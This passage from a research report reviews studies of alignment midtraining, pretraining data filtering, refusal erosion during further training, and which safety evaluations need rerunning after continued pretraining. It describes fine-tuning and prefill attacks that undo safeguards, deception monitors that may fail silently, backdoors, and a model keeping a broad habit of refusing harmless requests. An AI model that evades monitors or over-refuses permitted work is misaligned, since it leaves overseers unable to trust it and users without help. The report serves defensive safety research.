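| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the benefit lasted through supervised fine-tuning and preference training. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model given good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The effect of the bad examples did not last, and after post-training the model that had read them behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away.

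When the good examples came only in a final billion tokens, half of which were replayed old data, the rate after post-training was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% for the model that had read about ten times as many good examples from the start. The average score on seven benchmarks was 49% for the ordinary model, 47% for the late version and 45% for the early version. On MMLU, however, the late version scored lowest, at 47%, compared with 51% for the early version and 53% for the ordinary model. The team trained each model only once, so some of these differences may be chance.

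The small gap between 15.2% and 13.2% gives some reason to doubt that the benefit comes from training early. Each article question had about 2,800 matching documents in which an AI behaved well. A model might learn what to do from these documents whenever it reads them, in which case the order of training would hardly matter. A fair test would give an ordinary finished model the same number of documents, followed by the same post-training. The late version comes close to that test, although it used far fewer documents. Results on the textbook questions show the effect extending only a little beyond the situations in the documents, because the same AI model wrote both sets of questions in the same format.

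A developer may still prefer to put safety text earlier, even if it works no better there, because any fine-tuning late in training can damage abilities the developer wants to keep. A well-behaved base model might also be less likely to pick up a bad goal early in post-training and then protect it from correction. That benefit is speculative, since the experiments did not test for it.

### How far late documents reach

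The two studies seem to disagree. Tice and colleagues found that late documents worked nearly as well as early ones, while Minder and colleagues found that late documents did little for values. The most likely reason is that the training text was closer to the test in the first study. Its synthetic documents describe situations much like the test questions, whereas the comments in the second study are about ordinary web pages and the test dilemmas are about unrelated subjects.

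Results from larger models fit this explanation. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) trained a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, on about 340 million tokens of the same kind of documents. This training came after pretraining and before post-training that focused on reasoning and included no safety training. On the original questions, the model that read good examples still did best and the one that read bad examples did worst, but the differences were smaller. On most of the more realistic chat tests, the two did about equally well, and neither did worse than a model that had read no such documents. On tests in which the model acts as an agent, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

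OpenAI suggests that training on documents about misbehaviour may make the subject more salient to the model, whether the AI in them behaves well or badly. That would also explain why examples of bad behaviour sometimes helped in the study by Tice and colleagues. OpenAI only tried adding the documents late in training, so its result doesn't show that the effect would have lasted longer if they had been added earlier.

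Small amounts of conflicting data can also override late training. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a shipping business with a written charter for assigning crews and trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens about it. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew gave the same answer. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A second version, fine-tuned with 164 of those examples replaced by ones that favoured the cheapest crew, followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, the two versions endorsed the charter about equally often, so asking them about it would not have revealed the change.

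The model also had trouble with rules that the fine-tuning examples never showed. It followed two such rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not been trained on documents about the charter. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the documents raised the rate only from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the documents described the two rules without showing anyone applying them. This is a serious weakness because the main reason to use such documents is to cover situations that nobody can demonstrate in advance.

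The evidence for adding documents late is better when the later training agrees with them. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model on 41 million tokens of documents about its intended rules, then fine-tuned it on examples of good behaviour. It misbehaved less in agent tests than a model given only the fine-tuning, whether they used 1,250 examples or 80,000. A developer who adds such documents late has to check that the later fine-tuning data doesn't contradict them. Baines and colleagues did not train any model on the charter from the start, so nobody knows whether the effect of early training would have lasted better through fine-tuning on the 164 examples.

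### Knowledge the model never had

Building safety in from the start is most clearly better than adding it late when the aim is to keep a model from knowing something. A model trained to refuse questions about biological weapons still has the knowledge, and an attacker who can change the weights can often recover it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers can consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind within several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer.

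As an alternative, the team filtered the pretraining data. A first check that needed little compute flagged documents with at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. In one version of the filter, a small classifier then reviewed the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The strictest version removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the pretraining documents. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute used for training. The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering.

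The filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered model on a multiple-choice test of biology related to weapons, and about the same on general tests. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times what the best post-training safeguards the team tested could withstand. The test questions are a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, so the result shows that the filtered models have difficulty learning the surrounding science, which may not mean they would be unable to help with a weapon.

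Continued pretraining could undo this protection by accident. The longest attack used 300 million tokens. If a company continued training a filtered model on 200 billion tokens of unfiltered web text, a run like Thomson's, and 0.15% of that text covered the missing subject, the model would see as much of it as in the attack. Text scattered through a large run may teach the subject less efficiently than a concentrated dataset, but nobody has tested this. Still, a company that builds on a filtered model should filter its own data in the same way, and so should anyone who replays a public dataset in place of the original training data.

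Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information it finds elsewhere. When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool might, the filtered models could use it. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts the model's internal activity on harmful subjects, helped prevent this. None of the defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied documents.

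A model may also work out a harmful answer from harmless facts. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, demonstrated this in an invented medical world, where some drugs cause dangerous effects. A user may ask what a drug does, but the model should refuse to name a drug that would cause a given harm. The team trained small models from scratch on different versions of the data and tried two attacks. One began the model's answer for it, and the other fine-tuned the model on harmless examples:

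| Pretraining data | Success when the attacker begins the answer | Success after fine-tuning | Accuracy on safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that names drugs for causing harm removed | 30.6% | 43.2% | 73.5% |
| Such text rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% | not given here |
| Harmful text removed, safety labels added | 7.6% | 2.2% | 75.0% |

The first model's training data left out which drug to use for a given harm but included side effects, from which the model could infer the drug. Removing the side effects as well brought the success of both attacks close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell to 53.9%. Filtering therefore works best when the dangerous knowledge is separate from knowledge that users need.

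### Training a model to check itself

The labels in the last row come from the method Li, Tang and colleagues propose. They split each pretraining document into short segments and used a small classifier to label the safety of each one. They inserted each label after its segment, and after an unsafe segment they also inserted an end-of-text marker. The model so learns to label its own writing as it generates it, and to stop if the writing becomes unsafe.

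The team tested this on real text with a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. They compared a version that had the labels in both pretraining and post-training with one that had them only in post-training. Using labels in both stages raised the share of unsafe answers the model recognized from 80.4% to 91.2%, but the share of its warnings that were correct fell slightly, from 97.8% to 94.9%.

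Both models withstood harmless fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the model with labels only in post-training quickly stopped checking itself, while the model with labels in both stages mostly continued. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the second model also saw far more labels. The gap between the two in recognizing unsafe answers narrowed as the models grew, up to the largest size tested, four billion parameters. The researchers suggest that labelling only the later part of pretraining might keep much of the benefit, but they didn't test this.

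The protection also depends on who controls the model. In the fine-tuning tests, the developer mixed about 30 of its own safety examples into the attacker's data and changed the prompt format so that every answer began with a check. A company that offers fine-tuning through its own service can do both, but people who download a model's weights can skip these measures. Without them, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 0% to 20.8% after harmless fine-tuning and from 7.0% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning. Building the habit in early was therefore not enough to protect a model whose weights anyone can download.

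### What a developer can still change

A developer who inherits a base model can still give it strong refusals. The late stages tested here were enough to produce them, and replaying a few thousand examples restored them after further training. The developer can also influence how the assistant behaves in situations they can describe and demonstrate. They should then test it on situations the documents did not cover, where late training was weakest, and judge it by its choices rather than its statements about its principles.

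Safety added late can't remove what a base model has already learned. Getting a model without that knowledge still requires a new training run or a base model that someone else has trained on filtered data. O'Brien and colleagues have released such models, but they are far less capable than the ones companies usually adapt.

It is less certain whether values belong in the same category. The experiment by Minder and colleagues suggests that they do, and that the advantage of starting early grows with scale, but it covered only two model sizes and used multiple-choice tests. That evidence alone would hardly justify the cost of a new pretraining run. A company already paying for a new run has much more reason to include safety data from early on, because the extra cost is small and the company can't revisit the choice later.

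Continued pretraining offers a middle course that none of these studies tried. Most of the late interventions used well under a billion tokens of safety text in a short stage at the end. A company that plans to train on 200 billion new tokens could spread comments or safety labels through all of them, exposing the model to safety data in a much wider range of situations. To find out whether this works more like early or late training, researchers would need to start two runs from an ordinary base model, with the same safety data spread through one and saved for the end of the other.

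## Do two models with the same test scores respond alike to further training?

Two models with the same test scores can respond very differently to further training. In the clearest experiment, two fine-tuned models with one billion parameters each refused almost the same share of harmful requests, but after identical further training, one lost a third more of its refusals than the other. Larger models show related effects, mostly in ability rather than safety.

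### Six versions of one base model

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, started from an early checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, trained on about 49 billion tokens. They made six copies and continued pretraining each on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text. Two kinds were ordinary web pages chosen by different filters. The other four were mathematical web pages, synthetic educational text, writing about how AI systems should behave, and safety text containing harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers.

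Every copy then received the same supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, some of them refusals, and the same preference training on 60,000 pairs of answers. The preference data rewarded helpfulness and did not target safety. The team repeated the post-training with three random seeds.

After supervised fine-tuning, the copies performed nearly alike. The copy trained on the first kind of web text and the copy trained on safety text differed by about a point on refusals, instruction following and general ability, and the safety copy did no better on any of the three. The match in general ability is weaker evidence of similarity than the other two, because these lightly trained models scored about 25% on MMLU, no better than guessing.

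A model can end with a high refusal rate because it started high or because it lost little. To separate the two, Lu and colleagues measure refusal erosion over the preference training alone. A version's protection, P, is how much less it erodes than the web version:

P_b(c) = E_b(web) − E_b(c)

where E_b(c) is the erosion of version c on a set of harmful requests b. Averaged over three test sets, the web version fell from 89.5% to 57.3%, an erosion of 32.2 points. The safety version fell from 88.2% to 64.2%, an erosion of 24.0 points, so its protection was 8.2 points. Comparing only the final refusal rates would give a gap of 6.9 points, because the safety version started slightly lower.

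| Test set | Erosion, web version | Erosion, safety version | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe requests | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

Mathematics and the second kind of web text gave no protection. The writing about AI behaviour also gave none on average, although it contained more explicit refusals than the safety text, so the safety version probably wasn't just copying refusal phrases. The synthetic educational text gave partial protection, and after preference training, the refusal rate of the version trained on it was statistically indistinguishable from the safety version's. It is therefore unclear which property of the text gives the protection.

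Lu and colleagues also gave the original checkpoint the same post-training without any extra pretraining, a comparison missing for Cisco's Foundation-Sec models. The checkpoint's refusal rate fell from 87.6% to 49.8%, a larger drop than in either the web or the safety version. So continued pretraining on web text did not harm later refusals here and may have helped. But 500 million tokens of general web pages is a much gentler change than 200 billion tokens weighted towards one profession.

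### Order, reinforcement learning and a second model

The team trained two more versions on both the safety text and the second kind of web text, in opposite orders, to test whether the safety text had to come last. During preference training, refusal fell by an average of 20.9 points in the version trained on the safety text last and 35.9 points in the version trained on it first, so another 500 million tokens of web text had removed the benefit.

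The difference between web and safety text also appeared with other kinds of further training and in a second model, Pythia 1B:

| Further training | Erosion, web version | Erosion, safety version | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences from human votes | 9.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, greatest common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 | 10.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, arithmetic puzzles | 18.2 | 10.5 | 7.7 |
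| Original preference data, Pythia 1B | 25.3 | 10.5 | 14.8 |

In the reinforcement learning experiments, the two versions learned about equally well, reaching 58.7% and 59.4% accuracy on common divisors and about 40% on the puzzles, so the safety version did not keep its refusals by learning less. In a check of one seed, preference training had also moved their weights by almost the same amount. The Pythia result is weaker evidence because the two versions started almost five points apart.

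### A broad habit of refusing

The safety version also kept more of its unnecessary refusals. In the same round of testing, its protection was 13.5 points on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless and borderline requests that models often refuse, and 13.2 points on XSTest's unsafe requests. A classifier that judged the answers themselves found at most a weak difference in how harmful they were. The safety version seems to have kept a general habit of refusing, with little sign of better judgment about which requests are dangerous.

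This doesn't always happen. The two Pythia versions refused the same share of OR-Bench-Hard requests, about 38%, even though the safety version kept more refusals of harmful requests. In the main OLMo experiment, the safety version also scored 0.9 points lower on average across four ability tests.

### How much late text does it take?

The effect nearly disappears in a model with much more pretraining. Lu and colleagues added the same 500 million tokens at later OLMo checkpoints. Protection was 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens of pretraining, 3.0 after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. These averages include test requests that also appear in the safety text, which is why the first is higher than 8.2. The 3.0-point figure has a standard deviation of 4.5 points, so the effect there could easily be zero.

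The added text was about 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of the earlier training in the three cases, and the team attributes the decline to this shrinking share. Shorter runs from the first checkpoint support that explanation, since adding 50 million tokens (0.1%) still gave clear protection but adding 5 million (0.01%) gave almost none.

The share may not be the whole explanation, however. After preference training, the web version of the 4-trillion-token model still refused 85% of the harmful requests, averaged over the three sets. So it lost at most 15 points, less than half the loss at the early checkpoint. Safety text may have less loss to prevent when the base model is better trained.

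### Learning something before post-training

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, found that models with nearly the same loss on a subject can forget different amounts of it after further training. They pretrained models with 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of web text, trained them on music data until they stopped improving, and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. Some of the models had also seen part of the music data during pretraining. All the models had nearly the same loss on music before the chemistry stage, but those with more early exposure forgot less about music afterwards. Early exposure also reduced forgetting when the researchers replaced one of the subjects with instruction following, and in models with one billion parameters.

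The models with early exposure had seen more music data, so the team ran a second test in which every model saw each music example exactly once. Moving some of the examples into pretraining made the models worse at music right after the music stage but better at it after the chemistry stage. Feng and colleagues conclude that it is best to divide the data between pretraining and post-training.

They explain the result with a simple linear network that learns its strongest features first. Suppose music has its own features with strength β, and music data makes up a share α of pretraining. Those features then have strength αβ in the pretraining data, and the network learns them if αβ is high enough, so a small α can suffice if β is large. A network pretrained without music data doesn't form these features, and later training can't create them. It has to learn music by changing features that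 other subjects also use, and training on chemistry overwrites those. Real language models are far more complicated, so this shows how early exposure could help but doesn't prove that it works this way.

In both studies, the text that helped came before post-training, so the benefit of "early" exposure need not contradict the finding that safety text must come last. Feng and colleagues mixed the music data into pretraining, while the unsuccessful order in the OLMo experiment put 500 million tokens of unrelated text between the safety text and post-training. Mixing safety text throughout continued pretraining might therefore work as well as saving it for the end, but neither study tested that. Feng and colleagues also didn't measure refusals or use preference training or reinforcement learning.

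### Flat and sharp minima

Two models with the same test score can differ in how quickly their performance would fall if their weights changed. The approximation used by Watts and colleagues implies that this depends on the curvature of the loss, which a test score does not measure.

Watts and colleagues reduce the curvature with sharpness-aware minimization, which trains the model to do well even after a small harmful change to its weights:

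min over θ of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + ε) ]

Here θ is the weights, L is the pretraining loss, and ε is a change no longer than ρ. At each step, the method moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This roughly doubles the compute for each step, so the team used the method only in the final 50-billion-token stage for OLMo-2-1B, where it adds a little over 1% to the total training compute.

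The resulting base model scored 42.9 on a set of standard tests, and one with ordinary mid-training scored 43.2. But when the team fine-tuned both to the same loss on new data, the first forgot less. Besides the 31% reduction on one mathematics dataset, it lost 22% less of its general ability after training on a second mathematics dataset and 35% less after instruction tuning. It also lost 40% less when the team compressed each weight to four bits. It had no advantage after training on music, and Watts and colleagues don't know why.

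Other pretraining settings can reverse a ranking in the same way. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, an 8-billion-parameter model trained without the final learning rate decay scored 0.8 points below the best model with decay. After supervised fine-tuning, it scored 1.1 points above the best model with decay. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found similar reversals with stronger weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero during training.

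Sensitivity to weight changes could explain most of these results, including the earlier finding that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune. In the linear network, early exposure stores a skill in directions that later training doesn't change, so the same amount of weight change damages it less. Lu and colleagues' results fit this account, since preference training changed both versions' weights by the same amount but removed more refusals from one. But they didn't measure curvature, and a test of the internal direction associated with refusal didn't clearly distinguish the two versions.

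Curvature is also only a partial explanation. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, among fine-tuned models with the same loss, the correlation between curvature and instruction following was only −0.19. The size of the weight change also matters, and whoever does the fine-tuning controls it. When Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter models at several learning rates, the lower rates preserved more general ability at the same fine-tuning loss.

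### Choosing among checkpoints of a 30-billion-parameter model

The largest direct test of whether base scores predict fine-tuned ones comes from *No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI on training a mixture-of-experts model from scratch. The model has 30 billion parameters, uses about 3 billion of them for each token, and trained on 11.8 trillion tokens. The team took 23 checkpoints and gave each a small dose of supervised fine-tuning. It compared them in two groups, because the later checkpoints received only half as much fine-tuning:

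| | Earlier group | Later group |
|---|---|---|
| Number of checkpoints | 13 | 10 |
| Rank correlation between base and fine-tuned scores | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Fine-tuned rank of the best base checkpoint | 3rd | 6th |
| Base rank of the best fine-tuned checkpoint | 6th | 3rd |

In both groups, the checkpoint with the highest base score scored lower after fine-tuning than the best checkpoint did, by 0.6 points in the first group and 1.1 in the second. The team fine-tuned each checkpoint only once, so random variation may explain some of this. Many of the base scores were also nearly tied. In the second group, the highest base score was 65.26, and the checkpoint that did best after fine-tuning had a base score of 65.21.

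Simply choosing the last checkpoint would have worked better. In both groups it was the best, and the number of pretraining steps has a rank correlation of about 0.96 with the fine-tuned score. Base test scores had stopped rising while the model was still improving. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which average base scores keep rising after post-trained performance has stalled. Longer pretraining helped in both groups, unlike in the OLMo experiments, where it caused hidden fragility.

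Base scores still predict a lot when models differ widely. In *Before They Can Solve* (2026), three base models solved 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2% of a set of programming tasks after identical fine-tuning, and tests designed for base models ranked them in the same order. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports a rank correlation of −0.92 between pretraining loss and models' reward at the start of reinforcement learning. A developer can use such measures to reject weak candidates, but should briefly try the next training stage on the remaining models before choosing one.

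### Should the same happens-after-training effects appear at frontier scale?

Larger models probably also differ in ways their scores don't show. The reversal without learning-rate decay appeared at 8 billion parameters, and *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found that a 14-billion-parameter model could still forget catastrophically with poor fine-tuning settings. In the small models of Watts and colleagues, the advantage of flatter minima grew with the length of pretraining and did not shrink with model size. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples could disrupt refusals in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but leaves open whether this also happens in frontier models.

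There is much less reason to expect a small amount of safety text to protect a frontier model. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model trained on 25 trillion tokens. For that model, the 0.1% to 1% that worked at the early OLMo checkpoint would be 25 billion to 250 billion tokens of safety text. Lu and colleagues had only 219 million distinct tokens. A developer would need to generate at least a hundred times as much, and even that much might not work on a fully trained model.

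Late training as a whole is still a sizable share of a run at this scale. Nemotron's learning rate fell over its last 5 trillion tokens, a fifth of the run, while continued training on 200 billion tokens would lengthen the run by 0.8%. The text used in late training could plausibly affect how the model responds to post-training, but small experiments may not show which text helps. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the data mixture that did best in models with 1.5 billion parameters was predicted to do worst on 11 of 13 tests at 31.2 billion parameters.

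Frontier developers can also include refusals in their preference data, which would directly counteract the erosion that Lu and colleagues measured. The erosion may therefore matter more to companies that fine-tune a released model without safety data. These companies see the model's scores but usually not what came last in its pretraining. Lu and colleagues want developers to report that information.

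## Which safety tests must be run again after continued training?

A developer should repeat nearly all safety tests on the finished model. Most safety results describe how one set of weights behaves, and continued pretraining changes those weights. The developer can assume for now that the new model has any problem the old tests found, but an old test that found no problem is weak evidence that the new model doesn't have one.

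### What OpenAI reused for o1

A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests. The card for o1, a reasoning model, covers tests of two checkpoints (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI tested a near-final checkpoint for dangerous capabilities, and external red-teamers attacked the same checkpoint to find its failures. After a little more post-training to improve how the model followed instructions and formats, OpenAI tested the released version for refusals, jailbreaks, hallucination and bias. It decided that the earlier "frontier" results still applied to the released version, noting that the base model was the same. OpenAI's *o3 mini system card* describes a similar pair of checkpoints with an unchanged base.

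In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had not tested the model it released. According to the system card, OpenAI ran the refusal tests on that model, but not the red teaming or the dangerous-capability tests. Reusing earlier results for those was reasonable if the final changes were as small as OpenAI described, because a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining. But a model that follows instructions better may also get further with a long, dangerous task, so an unchanged base model isn't enough by itself to justify reusing results. Continued pretraining changes the base model, so the argument no longer applies.

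Other results in the card differ a lot between related versions. One bias test asks about people from different social groups without giving enough information to answer. The earlier o1-preview correctly chose "unknown" 63% of the time, and o1 did so 96% of the time. But o1 answered fewer harmless requests that sound dangerous, 94% compared with 97.6% for o1-preview.

### Which old results still hold?

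Each kind of evidence depends on a different assumption:

| Evidence | The old result holds if | After continued pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | The model has gained no relevant knowledge or skill | Fails, often by design |
| Refusals and jailbreak resistance | Later training has left the assistant's behaviour alone | Fails, whether the run began from a base model or an assistant |
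| Over-refusal | The model draws the line between harmless and harmful requests in the same place | Fails, and the change can go either way |
| Honesty | The model knows the same facts and admits ignorance as often | Fails, because the model learns some facts and forgets others |
| Bias | The model's associations and answering habits are the same | Doubtful, since new text brings its own slant |
| Privacy | The training text is the same and the model remembers it equally well | Fails for new text, and old leaks may remain |
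| Backdoors | The first search was thorough and the new text contains no poison | Nobody can confirm either condition |
| Interpretability probes | The same internal activity still has the same meaning | Unknown until someone checks |
| Monitors tuned to the old model | The new model's outputs resemble the old ones | Unknown until someone checks |

Continued training can give a model a dangerous capability even when the new data contains nothing overtly dangerous. Training on more code, for example, may make a model better at finding security flaws. Refusals can hide what a model is able to do, so testers also need to prevent them. For this reason, when the US standards agency NIST compared Kimi K3 with other models at writing software exploits, it tested the closed American models with their system-level safeguards switched off.

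Refusals and over-refusals belong in the same test, because a model can improve on either by getting worse at the other. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model from Reflection AI, reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. The test also has to be hard enough to detect small changes. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card reports that recent models score almost perfectly on the company's standard refusal test, so that test is no longer useful for this purpose.

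Probes and monitors can fail without any visible sign. For o1, OpenAI had GPT-4o read the model's reasoning and look for deception. On o1-preview, this monitor was 92% accurate on a small set of examples and flagged 0.17% of about 100,000 answers. If a developer used the same monitor on a model with a new writing style and the flags fell by half, the model might be more honest, or the monitor might be missing more deception. The developer would need labelled examples from the new model to find out which. Tools that read internal activity, such as probes, depend more directly on the weights. Guo and colleagues found that the weight directions most important for safety shifted as they trained a model on one subject after another, so a probe fitted to the old model needs at least to be checked again, and probably refitted.

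Some safety protections carry over because they don't depend on the model. A filter that checks only the user's request works as well with the new model as with the old one, provided users send similar requests. A filter on the model's answers needs retesting because the answers have changed.

### What two recent reports tested

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot AI's technical report, describes one of the largest continued-pretraining runs made public. Moonshot started from a checkpoint near the end of Kimi K2's pretraining, which had used 15 trillion tokens, and trained on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. The main evaluation covers 46 benchmarks in reasoning, coding, images, video and computer use, but none that meas
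 refusals, jailbreak resistance or social bias. Moonshot may have run such tests, but a company choosing a model to build on can't use results that weren't published.

One of the 46 is CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities in real software from a general description of the weakness. Kimi K2.5 scored 41.3, between Gemini 3 Pro at 39.9 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 50.6. Moonshot presents this as a strength in coding, but a safety assessor would treat it as evidence of a potentially dangerous capability. The assessor would also want Kimi K2's score to see how much the extra training had added, but the report doesn't give it.

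Cursor then continued pretraining from Kimi K2.5 to make Composer 2. Besides the three coding benchmarks, its report mentions tests of how the agent handles vague requests and interruptions, follows instructions, writes clean code and avoids editing files when the user has only asked a question. During reinforcement learning, the team also watched for odd habits, such as leaving long reasoning in code comments, and added rewards to discourage them. But the report contains no test of harmful requests, jailbreaks or prompt injection, in which a file or web page contains instructions meant to hijack the agent. Of these, prompt injection tests matter most for an agent that searches the web and runs commands. The report mentions refusals only in a note that OpenAI's safety filters refused eight benchmark tasks across two of its models and that Cursor scored those tasks as zero.

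Cursor also did not cite safety as a reason for choosing Kimi K2.5 over DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5. *Model Drop*, by the newsletter writer handyai, reports that the next version, Composer 2.5, launched without a system card.

Beam's developer trained the model from scratch and had no earlier model's results to rely on. The developer's report is therefore a useful checklist for anyone who continues training a model. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, prompt injection and child safety, in both conversations and agent tasks, and includes tests by outside companies.

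### Comparing the old and new models

The first step is to rerun the tests on the old model. Scores from its original report aren't a reliable baseline, because graders, policies and test sets change. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns against comparing new scores with previously published ones, and gives new scores for the latest versions of four earlier models. OpenAI had also merged two overlapping categories, "hate" and "harassment", so a category with the same name may cover different prompts.

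The full design compares three models: the old model, the continued model, and a control trained for equally long on the old data mixture. The first two are enough to decide whether to release the continued model, and the control helps the developer tell whether the new data caused a problem. A developer who can't afford a full-size control can use a smaller model from the same family, though the result will be less certain.

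All three models then go through the same tests at three points:

1. **Before post-training.** The developer tests for dangerous knowledge, memorized text and known backdoor triggers. If the run began from an assistant, its remaining refusals show how much damage post-training will have to repair.
2. **After identical post-training.** This is the time for the complete set of tests. The developer runs them with and without the system prompt.
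3. **After a short, harmless fine-tune.** One pass through a set of school mathematics problems is enough, followed by the refusal and over-refusal tests. Sam and colleagues used this as their last stage. It can expose a difference in refusal erosion between two models that had matched until then.

At least three random seeds for the post-training and the fine-tune will give some idea of how much the results vary by chance.

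Forgetting can spoil the comparison. Kyle O’Brien, who worked on *Alignment Pretraining*, writes in an online comment that safety researchers often leave out replay when they continue training a model, and then get incoherent answers and catastrophic forgetting. Such a model may refuse less because it has forgotten how to be an assistant, whatever the new text was about. It may also seem safer because its harmful answers no longer make sense. The control doesn't solve this problem, since a model trained on its old mixture is unlikely to forget much. The developer should include replay in the main run and measure general ability and instruction following alongside safety. If both have dropped sharply, the developer can learn little about the new data from a change in refusals. When a model's training data is unpublished, O’Brien suggests that it probably included most of Common Crawl, a public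 archive of web pages. The developer could also use that archive to approximate the old mixture for the control.

The choice of prompts can also favour one model. OpenAI built its harder refusal tests around conversations that its existing models had handled badly. Such tests are good at finding weaknesses, but they put the old model at a disadvantage because its failures determined which prompts were included. A new model that fails just as often, but on other prompts, would score higher. For a fair comparison, the developer should choose the prompts before seeing either model's answers.

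### How many prompts are enough?

Suppose the old model refuses 95% of harmful requests and the developer wants to detect a fall to 92%. If each model answers its own random sample of prompts, the number needed per model is

n = (z_α + z_β)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z_α is 1.96, and for an 80% chance of detecting the fall, z_β is 0.84. The calculation is

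n = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,056

Many safety tests are much smaller. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open model, describes a large red-teaming exercise that used 72 datasets but only 200 prompts from each. With 200 prompts per model, a developer would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% only if the new rate were about 87% or lower. Pooling the datasets gives a much more precise average, but a large fall in one category may barely change it. Testing the 72 datasets separately at the 5% level would produce three or four false alarms on average, even if nothing had changed.

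Giving both models the same prompts usually reduces the number needed. Some requests are hard for any model to judge, so the two models tend to fail on the same ones, and this shared variation cancels out when the developer compares them prompt by prompt. If ψ is the share of prompts on which one model refuses and the other doesn't, the formula becomes

n = (z_α + z_β)² [ψ − (p₁ − p₂)²] / (p₁ − p₂)²

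| Share of prompts on which the models differ | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 12.2% (no relationship between their failures) | 1,056 |
| 8% | 690 |
| 5% | 428 |

The first row gives the same answer as the formula for separate samples. In the last row, the new model stops refusing 4% of the prompts and starts refusing another 1%. The developer won't know ψ in advance but can estimate it from a small trial.

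A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the models are equally safe, because the test may have been too small to detect a difference. It is better to decide beforehand how large a fall would be acceptable, then check whether the confidence interval rules out anything worse. If both models refuse 95% of 1,056 separate prompts, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 1.9 points either side of zero, which rules out a 3-point fall.

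These calculations treat the two models as fixed, which is right when the developer is deciding whether to release one of them. For a general claim about a training method, differences between runs also matter. In one of the OLMo experiments by Lu and colleagues, the measured protection had a standard deviation of 4.5 points. With that much variation, three runs would leave a standard error of 2.6 points, too large to reliably detect a 3-point effect however many prompts were used.

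Detecting changes in rare failures takes far larger samples. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final answer to each. It used the results to forecast that the share of answers with disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. Detecting a rise that small would take about 235,000 answers from each model, by the first formula. Pairing may not help much here, since paired samples made little difference to the margins of error when OpenAI checked its simulation against real GPT-5.5 traffic. A few hundred test prompts would almost certainly miss the change, but companies with many users can collect enough answers by reusing conversations in this way, if their users have agreed to it.

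### What a lineage record should contain

To decide which earlier safety findings still apply to a model, a developer needs to know which model it was built on. Companies can leave this out when they release a model. *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (eWeek) reports that Cursor's launch post for Composer 2 did not name the base model, Kimi K2.5, and that co-founder Aman Sanger later called the omission "a miss". Willison (2026) quotes Moonshot's confirmation that Cursor had used Kimi K2.5 under an authorized commercial partnership.

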